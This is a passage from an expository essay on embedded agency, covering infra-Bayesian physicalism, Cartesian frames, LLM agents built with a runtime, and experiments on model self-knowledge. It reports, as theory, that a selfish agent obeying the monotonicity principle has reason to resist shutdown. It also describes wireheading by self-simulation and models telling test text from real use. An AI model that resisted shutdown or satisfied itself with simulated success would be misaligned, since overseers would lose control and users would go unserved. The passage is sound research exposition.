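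The transform also needs infra-Bayesian beliefs. Kosoy explained in a comment that with ordinary Bayesian beliefs it gives the useless result that, more or less, every program is always running. Comparing the two cases requires the robot's hypothesis to leave both answers open without assigning them fixed probabilities.

"Running" has a very broad meaning here. For example, Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, counts arranging 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid as computing 7 × 9.

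### How the robot finds itself

One of the programs is the robot's own source code, G, which takes a history h of actions and observations and returns the next action, G(h). To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see the hammer fall, the robot takes a history that ends with the 13 pictures of the hammer and compares a world in which its code responds by raising the arm with one in which its code responds by keeping still. If the two worlds differ, something in them is running the robot's code on those pictures, which is how this formalism defines the robot seeing them.

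The robot therefore doesn't need a separate bridge hypothesis that singles out a camera, a cable or a register as the place where its data arrive. If engineers moved its program to a new processor, the same comparison would find it there. This also largely removes the problem of privilege, because a law of physics that depended on the robot's pixels would again need a long description.

A hypothesis can also describe a world that doesn't contain the robot. The robot's choices wouldn't matter in such a world, so it can ignore that hypothesis. Hypotheses that make its existence likely influence its decisions more, so theories of evolution and cosmology are useful to it.

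The number of copies makes no difference, though. Kosoy doubts that copies can be counted. Two servers in separate rooms may seem to run two copies of an AI, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps part of the sensory channel. Kosoy and Appel fix the possible actions and observations in advance, as Hutter did, and the history h is a sequence of these. If someone fits the robot with a microphone, its code can use the sound only if its designers allowed for such inputs. Unlike in AIXI, however, h is not the only way the world can affect the robot.

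The formalism also distinguishes true memories from false ones. The robot evaluates a policy by working out what would happen if its code followed that policy. Kosoy and Appel reject the simplest way of doing this, which is to apply the policy to every history, including any that a prankster might invent and feed to the code. A robot that reasoned this way could never trust its memory, so it could never learn.

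In Kosoy and Appel's version, which they call tentative, the robot takes responsibility for its response to a history only if the world has also run its code on every earlier part of that history and got the results the robot remembers. If the prankster gives the robot false memories of last week, its reaction to them counts as an outside event. Switching the robot off overnight doesn't affect its responsibility, because the history continues from the same point in the morning.

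### The hammer, the chip and the clean floor

The robot's preferences can't be about physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states. If the robot wanted a clean floor, it would need a translation from quantum fields into floors, which would bring back bridge hypotheses and their problems. Kosoy and Appel instead define preferences over which computations the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent wants the world to run its own code on pleasant inputs. An agent that wants diamonds has to choose a theory of physics that defines "diamond" and want the world to run that physics with plenty of diamond in it.

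For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel suggest the following loss, which the agent tries to keep low:

$$L_{\text{phys}}=\min_{h}\;\max_{d\,\supseteq\,h}\;L(d)$$

Here h is any history that the agent really experiences, d is any way of continuing it to the end of the agent's maximum lifespan, and L(d) is the loss for that whole life. If the history stops early, the agent uses the loss of the worst possible continuation.

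Suppose the robot's maximum lifespan is ten cycles and it loses 1 for every cycle in which it doesn't sweep. The hammer has an even chance of falling on the robot's steel case after the fifth cycle. If it destroys the processor, nothing in the workshop will depend on what the robot's code would return for a longer history, so the world will have stopped running the code. The robot then loses 1 for each of the five missing cycles. Its expected loss is 2.5 if it just sweeps, but 1 if it spends the first cycle pushing the case out from under the shelf, so it moves the case.

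Orseau and Ring's formula led to the same decision, but the designers made it, whereas here the robot makes it using a hypothesis in which its own reasoning can stop. Death also no longer has the implicit value of 0 that it had for AIXI. Adding 1 to the loss for every cycle wouldn't make the hydraulic press attractive, because an early death is always scored as if the remaining cycles went as badly as possible.

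The robot can now represent the failing memory chip too. When the chip fails, the machine in the steel case stops running the robot's code on its true history. A hypothesis can describe this like any other physical event, so the robot has a reason to repair the chip in advance. If it doesn't, the formalism doesn't guarantee how well it will learn afterwards. Ogren notes that formal guarantees and learning depend on assumptions, including an uncorrupted memory.

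Wireheading is still a problem. Under the selfish loss, only the best-off copy of the robot counts, so the robot could run its own code on a spare computer and continue its real history with invented pictures of a clean floor. Kosoy and Appel accept that an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation. This is the delusion box problem again, and it arises even though the robot correctly understands its own hardware.

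Giving a robot preferences about floors instead of pictures might not help. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian physicalism commits an agent to the view that a thing and a simulation of it are no different. A robot that wanted clean floors might therefore be satisfied by a detailed enough simulation of them while its owners' floors stayed dirty.

### The monotonicity principle

The oddest consequence of the original formalism is that an agent cannot prefer that a program not run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle:

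$$\alpha\subseteq\alpha'\;\Rightarrow\;L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\alpha')$$

A smaller α means the physical world settles more mathematical facts, so it is running more computations. The principle requires that additional computations never increase the agent's loss.

Suppose a program simulates a person in pain, and the robot considers unplugging every computer in the workshop to keep the program from running. The bridge transform never rules out that the program is running somewhere anyway. The robot judges each plan by its worst case, in which the program runs whether or not the robot unplugs the computers, so unplugging them gains nothing.

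The transform can't rule this out because any description of the world might leave out finer detail. In Kosoy's example, a description in terms of quantum fields might miss smaller structure that encodes large numbers of suffering people. Finer detail can reveal more running programs, but it can't show that a program known to be running wasn't.

Kosoy illustrated the principle with an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. The world may run the agent's code on the red room, the green room, both or neither. The agent must rank "both" best and "neither" worst, but it can prefer either color to the other.

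Because running more programs can never raise an agent's loss, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and creating an extra, disconnected world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, which Kosoy and Appel acknowledge gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Two agents also can't have exactly opposite preferences unless neither cares which programs run, because any extra program that lowered one agent's loss would raise the other's.

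People don't seem to have preferences like these, since most of us can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that we should accept the principle.

They also suggested that an agent can never be sure that death is the end. It would give some probability to an afterlife, which could make death look better than the worst outcome. That would explain ordinary preferences by appealing to the kind of belief that Bensinger criticized in AIXI.

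They also argued that the practical harm might be small, because an AI that learned its user's preferences and then made them monotonic would probably go wrong only in unusual cases. In one, the AI must choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future. In another, the AI tries to satisfy several users by creating a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. They admitted that they might have overlooked other failures.

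In a later review of the post, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. She said that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", though the formalism was still her best guess about naturalized induction. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle also follows from infra-Bayesianism without the physicalism, given some reasonable extra assumptions, and that this makes the theory significantly less useful. If so, changing only the bridge transform may not be enough to avoid the principle.

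### The non-monotonic version

Ogren's post presents a version without the principle and credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. It calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and replaces it with a "conservative" one. Roughly, the conservative transform keeps only the possibilities in which the world runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires. If the lamp is always off and the robot doesn't know whether the number is prime, the only α left is {0, 1}, so the program isn't running.

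The robot can now prefer that a program not run, so unplugging the computers can make a difference. Death no longer has to be the worst outcome, and a selfish agent can care about copies other than the best-off one. An agent that wants to avoid simulating a person in pain has a reason to predict that person's behavior with rough rules instead of a detailed simulation.

The drawback is that learning more can add possibilities as well as remove them. In the broken lamp example, suppose someone adds to the hypothesis that the number is not prime, without changing anything about the lamp. Now 0 is the only output the hypothesis allows, so α has to be {0}, which means that the program is running. Because of one mathematical fact, the robot goes from being certain that the program isn't running to being certain that it is. Under the liberal transform, the robot considered both possible from the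 start, so the new fact only rules one out.

The conservative transform is also overconfident when the robot knows very little. Ogren points out that if a hypothesis doesn't specify how a world's only physical state relates to a program, the conservative transform rules out any connection between them, whereas the liberal transform allows every possibility.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar change in 2021. They described it as an easy way to escape monotonicity but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren describes the missing connection to learning theory as the formalism's biggest remaining gap, so it is still unclear whether Kosoy and Appel were right.

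### What they have proved and what a computer could run

Kosoy and Appel's theorems cover finite sets of programs and physical states. They prove that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis, and that ignoring α gives back the original hypothesis. They also prove that when the environment affects a selfish physicalist agent only through its inputs, the agent evaluates its policies exactly as a Cartesian agent would. A chess program would therefore do no worse by using the formalism. This equivalence can fail if something simulates the agent in situations that never arise.

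The researchers developing infra-Bayesian physicalism have not proved that a physicalist agent learns well. Kosoy told Filan that she expected simple guarantees to be possible. For example, if a harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. But a robot can't safely test a hammer on its own processor, so such a guarantee wouldn't cover the case that matters most here.

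The claim that physicalist agents would be harder for simulators to fool is also a conjecture. Kosoy and Appel argue that describing the ordinary workshop no longer takes extra bits for a bridge, so the sender's world should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely. Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with one another. If so, an AI couldn't conclude that it was in a simulation while its designers, with the same evidence, saw no reason to think so. But the 2021 post doesn't define the simplicity prior that these arguments depend on.

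Quantum mechanics presents another difficulty, because the formalism uses probabilities over definite physical states. In Kosoy's proposed solution, every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis does not specify how the values are correlated. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops this solution with examples and theorems, but calls the framework "somewhat tentative". Several of its proofs use the monotonicity principle, so they may not hold in Ogren's version.

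Kosoy and Appel's work raises another problem for Xia's suggestion that AIXI could adopt an embedded reasoner. They point out that a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's own source code, but AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code. Kosoy later softened this objection, suggesting that a Cartesian agent with access to a powerful enough computer might be able to run a short version of its own code on it and so discover physicalism for itself. She still expected some advantage in starting out as a physicalist.

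Even a small version of the formalism would be hard to run directly. With ten programs that each return a 0 or a 1, Γ has 1,024 elements, and α has about $2^{1024}$ possible values, a number with 309 digits. A practical agent would need shortcuts, and Kosoy and Appel hadn't worked out how much computation the bridge transform requires.

Kosoy told Filan that whether the whole agent is computable, and how much computation it needs, depends on its prior, as it does for ordinary learning agents. With a prior like Solomonoff's, the agent would be uncomputable, like AIXI, and a bounded version, like AIXItl, would still need a very large amount of computation. She had some very preliminary results suggesting that, in certain simple environments, infra-Bayesian agents need about as much computation as ordinary ones. Those results don't cover agents that also have to locate themselves in the world.

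## Where to draw the line between agent and world, 2018–2026

An infra-Bayesian physicalist has to locate itself in a world that has no line around the agent. Other researchers have kept the line but treat it as a choice people make when describing a situation. The workshop robot's arm can count as part of the robot or as part of the workshop, depending on what we want to explain. On this view, drawing a line is harmless unless the agent assumes that only data can cross it.

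### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which for him is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and the only thing he doesn't know is which one it is. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it.

Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" (2018), lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts. Both she and her surroundings can change her. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, who acts on his world from outside it, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy.

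"Embedded Agency" (2018) sorts the difficulties of an agent that is part of its world into four problems. The agent has to choose between actions that are themselves facts about that world. It has to model a world too big to fit inside it. It has to build or become a smarter successor that it can trust. It also has to stop its own parts from working against it. For example, a subroutine that it set up to earn money might make plans that wreck its other goals.

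A projector hypothesis hides the problem of choice completely. The environment program takes the action as an input, so AIXI can try every action and read off the result. Emmy has no such function. If she knows herself well, she may already know what she will do. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome B given an action A is

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\ \text{and}\ B)}{P(A)}$$

If Emmy is certain that she won't do A, this is zero divided by zero.

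Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with an agent that tries to get as much money as possible by taking either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It gets whichever bill it takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the 10.

Let P be the statement that if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets nothing. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the \$5. The first half of P would then be true because the agent would get \$5, and the second half would be true because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can prove that a proof of P would make P true in this way. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement,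 so if the agent searches for long enough, it proves P and takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the \$10 the default. An agent with no default could take either bill, depending on which proof it found first. AIXI couldn't mistakenly take the \$5 this way, because its design always clearly defines what would happen if it acted differently. Defenders of separating the agent from the world can fairly count that in AIXI's favor.

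AIXI avoids the problems of successors and rebellious parts only because its assumptions leave them out. It assumes that it will make every later choice itself, and none of its hypotheses describes it as having parts. A Cartesian agent can still face the problem of a world too large to model. A chess program, for example, can be Cartesian and far too small to model the building it runs in, so its designers have to use crude models anyway. A projector hypothesis hides only the fact that those models also leave out the agent.

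### One robot, two lines

Garrabrant later tried to keep Alexei's free choice without his separation from the world. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as three things:

$$C=(A,\,E,\,\cdot),\qquad \cdot : A\times E\to W$$

A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each way the agent can choose to be (the set A) and a column for each way the environment can be (the set E). A rule, written as a dot, gives the resulting world for each pair. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a frame is a way of dividing up the world in thought, and the same worlds allow many frames. Garrabrant hopes that frames will replace the cybernetic agent model, which treats inputs and outputs as basic, whereas a frame derives them from the table.

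Outputs become the facts that the agent controls. The agent can ensure a fact if the fact is true in every entry of some row, because choosing that row guarantees the fact whatever the environment does. It can prevent a fact if the fact is false in every entry of some row, and it controls a fact if it can both ensure and prevent it.

Inputs become the facts that the agent observes, which here means that its choices can depend on them. The agent observes a fact if, for every pair of its options, it also has an option that has the same result as the first where the fact is true and the same result as the second where the fact is false.

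Suppose the robot's arm has its own motor chip, which puts the arm up or down. The controller in the steel case turns the wheels or keeps them still, and it can read the arm's position from a switch in the shoulder. If nothing else matters, there are four possible worlds. If we draw the line around the whole machine, the agent has four options, one for each world, and the table has a single column.

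When we draw the line around the controller, the arm moves into the environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, call this step "externalizing". The worlds are the same as before, but the table is different:

| Controller's option | Arm up | Arm down |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the wheels | Up, turning | Down, turning |
| Keep the wheels still | Up, still | Down, still |
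| Turn them only if the arm is up | Up, turning | Down, still |
| Turn them only if the arm is down | Up, still | Down, turning |

Moving the line changes the agent's relation to the arm:

| Fact | Whole machine | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is up | Controls it | Observes it |
| The wheels turn | Controls it | Controls it |
| The wheels turn exactly when the arm is up | Controls it | Controls it |

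The whole machine, which contains the switch, cannot observe its own arm. To observe it, the machine would need an option for every conditional plan, including "lower the arm if it is up, and raise it if it is down". No option can carry out that plan, because whichever position the arm ended up in would be the wrong one. Garrabrant proves that no agent both controls and observes the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one possible state.

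A frame can also include the destruction of its own agent. Suppose we add a column to the controller's table in which a hammer wrecks the steel case before the controller acts. All four entries in this column are the same wrecked robot. (Garrabrant's example is a meteor that strikes before the agent is born.) Since every row now contains that world, the controller no longer controls anything. It can still ensure that either the wheels turn or a hammer hits the case. Strangely, the controller also counts as observing the hammer blow, because all its options have the same result there.

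We could move a memory chip outside the line in the same way and treat its failure as another column in the table. But whatever we leave inside still simply chooses, and the table does not show how well it reasons. To learn how a failing part affects the reasoning, we have to move that part outside too, and the same question comes up for the parts that remain.

More importantly, a frame gives the agent no way to learn. It assigns no probabilities to the columns, so there is nothing to update when a picture arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments to future work. Also, if a table covers a whole year of choices, the only things that count as observable are those the agent can act on when the year begins, although Garrabrant addresses time at the end of his series. The *Introduction* limits the theory to what an agent could do, setting aside what it does or should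 do. Naturalized Cai could use a frame to list its options, but it would still need hypotheses about the grid and a prior over them.

### How arbitrary the line is

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from an agent's options to whether something is an agent at all. They use a common definition of an agent as something that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior choice by whoever describes the system.

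Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary. The stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Machine learning has the same ambiguity. We can draw the line around an entire neural network and its random number generator, or only around the network's last few layers, and the best policy can change as a result. Assigning goals involves a similar choice. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

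Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical and still needs a formal proof, and they don't know which principles should guide the choice of frame. Their examples make a convincing case about boundaries. But if their argument is right, a defender of AIXI might reply that the line AIXI draws between agent and world is as good as any other.

This reply conflates a frame with a projector hypothesis. A frame draws a line between agent and environment and allows the environment to do anything, including wrecking the agent. A projector hypothesis adds the physical claim that only data can cross the line, which is false of a real robot wherever we draw the line.

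### Software and the machine that runs it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to a different line, between software and hardware. He argues that treating an intelligent machine as a software mind in a hardware body repeats Descartes' mistake. An interpreter turns programs into physical behavior, much as Descartes thought the pineal gland turned mental events into physical ones.

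Bennett writes the relationship, very informally, as

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

Here $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ is the reality in which it succeeds or fails. Success depends on $f_2(f_1)$, so calling a program intelligent means little without specifying its interpreter. The same instructions might make a robot sweep the floor on one processor and spin in circles on another.

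Bennett builds on Leike and Hutter's result about unlucky choices of universal machine. AIXI is the most intelligent policy only if whoever measures its intelligence uses the same universal machine. Otherwise, it can be as though AIXI lived in one reality while someone judged its success in another.

His alternative rearranges the formula as $f_2(f_3(f_1))$. The laws of nature are the interpreter that runs the environment, and the mind is part of the environment. This follows enactivism, the view that thinking happens through a body's activity in its surroundings. On this view, when someone does a sum with pen and paper, the pen and paper are part of the thinking.

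Bennett starts with a set of states of the environment and defines a fact as a set of states in which something is true. He then picks a finite vocabulary of facts, such as all the facts about one computer, and calls it an abstraction layer. A statement is any set of these facts that can be true together. A policy is a statement that limits how the system may complete an incomplete description of its situation.

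In this setting, the system learns by choosing the weakest policy that fits its examples, meaning the one compatible with the most statements. Suppose the vocabulary has only three facts (the case is warm, the fan is on, the lamp is on), which can occur in any combination. In all the examples, the case is warm and the correct response includes turning on the fan. The policies "fan on" and "case warm and fan on" both fit. The system chooses "fan on" because four statements in this vocabulary include it, while only two include both facts.

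Bennett prefers weakness to simplicity because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, whereas weakness depends on what a policy allows. He has proved elsewhere that if every task is equally likely, no other rule learns from fewer examples. In his experiments, weak policies generalized at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

The objection is correct about hardware. Every program in a robot is an arrangement of its chips, and a claim about the program's behavior assumes that the chips work. But Bennett is mainly concerned with how to measure intelligence. He does not define an agent, because he sees little point in separating one from its environment, and his alternative doesn't explain how a robot would come to expect the loss of its own memory.

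Choosing a vocabulary raises the same question of where to draw the line. Someone has to decide which facts belong to the abstraction layer, which Bennett compares to a window onto the part of the environment where the thinking happens. A policy that is weak in one vocabulary may not be weak in another. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence avoids this problem by using the best possible vocabulary, but he acknowledges that finding it would require searching through infinitely many.

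### Language models with an engineered body

Engineers deliberately divide many current AI agents into two parts. The core is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A second program, the runtime, turns the model's text into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this arrangement "Cartesian agency" and the boundary between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut".

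If such an agent ran the workshop robot, the owner would type a request to clean the floor. The runtime would put this request into a prompt with a list of the available tools and notes on earlier steps. The model would write its reasoning and name a tool, such as the broom arm. The runtime would read the instruction, move the arm and add a text description of the result to the prompt. This cycle would repeat until the runtime's stopping conditions were met. The runtime also controls what the agent may do, what it stores in memory and how often it retries a failed step. The model gets information about these controls only if the runtime includes it in the prompt.

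The essay contrasts this with the brain, where prediction evolved to help control the body and is still closely tied to muscles, memory and the senses. A language model learns to predict first, and engineers add control afterwards.

This order lets an agent use solutions recorded in human text instead of spending a long time discovering them by trial and error. It also lets engineers hand calculations to reliable tools, log every action and block dangerous ones without retraining the model.

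The essay argues that this design also has several drawbacks. Everything the model contributes has to pass through text or commands that the runtime can read, which may leave out information that matters for good control, such as the model's uncertainty. Small changes to prompt wording or memory format can change the agent's behavior. A poor runtime can also hide a model's abilities, so that a minor repair suddenly makes the agent much more capable. A model trained mostly on records of other people's actions may produce fluent text about a task without being able to estimate its chance of success with a particular arm on a particular floor.

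The essay compares three designs, which differ in where control lies:

| Design | Where control lies | Claimed advantage | Claimed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services, which advise people but don't act on their own | Mostly with people, institutions and strict runtime rules | Useful planning and checking without an independent actor | People may trust bad advice or stop paying attention |
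| Cartesian agents | Split between the model and the runtime | Fast progress from tools, and steps that engineers can inspect | Sensitivity to the interface, and errors that build up over long tasks |
| Integrated agents, which learn most of the control themselves | Mostly inside the learned system | Better recovery when conditions change | Harder to inspect and restrain |

These comparisons are arguments based on other people's research, and the essay reports no experiment that compares the designs directly. It leaves open which will do best, but predicts a drift toward integrated agents because developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own tool use. A model trained this way learns for itself when to stop, what to remember and how to recover, even if the text interface stays in place.

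### A narrow interface and a belief about it

An agent with a Cartesian cut doesn't necessarily form only projector hypotheses. The essay calls its term "not a metaphysical claim" and uses it to describe how engineers build a system, whatever the system believes.

Suppose a language model runs on the chips in the robot's steel case and receives information about the workshop only as lines of text. One line mentions a hammer near the edge of the shelf. The model can write that the hammer might fall on the computer it is running on, and ask the runtime to have the case moved. Although its information comes only through text, this hypothesis treats the model's own reasoning as something that happens inside the workshop.

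Conversely, engineers could give a robot thousands of sensors and a single network that learns everything from camera to motor, yet have it plan as if its later choices would always be as good as its present ones. In the essay's terms, this robot would be an integrated agent, but it would still sweep the floor instead of repairing its failing memory chip.

The cut between model and runtime limits what the model can find out. The runtime keeps the agent's memory, so if the runtime wrongly records that the floor is clean, the model receives that record as its past. Unlike AIXI, a language model can consider that the record might be wrong, but it can check the record only against other text that the runtime supplies.

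It is also unclear how much a written sentence reveals about the model that produced it. A model may write that a hammer could destroy its computer because similar sentences are common in its training text, and still plan as though nothing could interrupt it. The essay warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Experiments on models' self-knowledge are therefore better evidence than such statements.

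### What language models know about themselves

*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model tried to work out what it was. The researchers connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, to a wheeled robot with a camera, a laser distance sensor and motion sensors. The robot explored a room for three and a half minutes and produced 657 sets of readings. After each set, the model guessed what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and where it was, using its earlier guesses as memory. Another language model graded the guesses from 0 to 5.

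The model first identified itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. Its identity scores soon settled near 4 and averaged 3.27. Full marks required naming the exact make of robot. The model averaged 3.37 for movement, 3.14 for size and 2.59 for its surroundings. Its size estimates were off by 41% to 56%, but the grader treated them as plausible for a mobile robot.

When the experimenters removed the camera, the identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often identified itself as a drone hovering in one place. Without its earlier guesses, the model became incoherent, and its scores jumped between 0 and 5.

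This is good evidence that a language model can infer a body from sensor readings, but it doesn't distinguish an embedded hypothesis from a projector hypothesis. An agent that believed it was watching a film shot from a wheeled robot could give all the same answers. "Robot" is also a questionable answer, because the sensor data went to Gemini through an online service. The robot carried the camera, but the model's computation took place elsewhere. A hammer blow to the robot would have cut off the readings and left the reasoning intact, as a projector hypothesis would predict. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not ask the model where its own computation took place.

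*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 14,381 items covering 15 abilities. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Two of the abilities concern a model's picture of its own situation.

One part of the benchmark tests whether a model knows what is impossible for it. For example, an item asks whether the model would do better to persuade someone with thoughtful replies or with its charm, wit and beauty. On average, models beat random guessing by 62% on these items, one of the smaller margins in the benchmark. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model has an embedded hypothesis, since a disembodied spectator would also know that it can't use physical beauty to persuade anyone.

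The other ability is recognizing whether text comes from ordinary use, training or a test. Li and colleagues gave a smaller set of questions to 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. Recognizing where text came from was the only ability in which the median model did better than the people. A model that does this well has learned something true about how people use it. But the task only requires classifying incoming text, which a Cartesian agent could learn to do as well as any other agent.

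Work on memory has mostly examined what a model has learned, not the hardware that stores it. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and nothing more. All the models tested could judge the extent of their knowledge once they were large enough, though the size required depended on the design. The robot with the failing chip would also have to expect to know less as the chip fails.

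Some results are harder to explain with a projector hypothesis, because the information doesn't come from the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on insecure code. The model could then say that it wrote insecure code, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behavior better than other models can, even when the other models have been trained on records of that behavior.

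Models can also detect some "concept injections", in which an experimenter alters a model's internal activity directly instead of sending it a message. Like damage to the hardware, though much milder, an injection changes the model's reasoning without passing through its sensory channel. A model that notices one has represented a change in its own processing. But noticing a past change is easier than foreseeing one and acting to prevent it, and a model could report something strange in its thoughts without connecting it to the hardware it runs on.

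None of these experiments tests the projector hypothesis itself, and no published test of it has come to light. A direct test would have to separate a loss of data from a loss of reasoning. Researchers could give an agent a list of easy and hard jobs and tell it that, halfway through, the runtime will replace its model with a much weaker one but leave its camera, tools and memory unchanged. An agent that expected its reasoning to get worse would do the hard jobs first, while one that expected to keep choosing equally well would have no reason to reorder them. Since a language model's training data may include advice to do the hard jobs first in such a case, the researchers would also need to try kinds of damage that people rarely write about.
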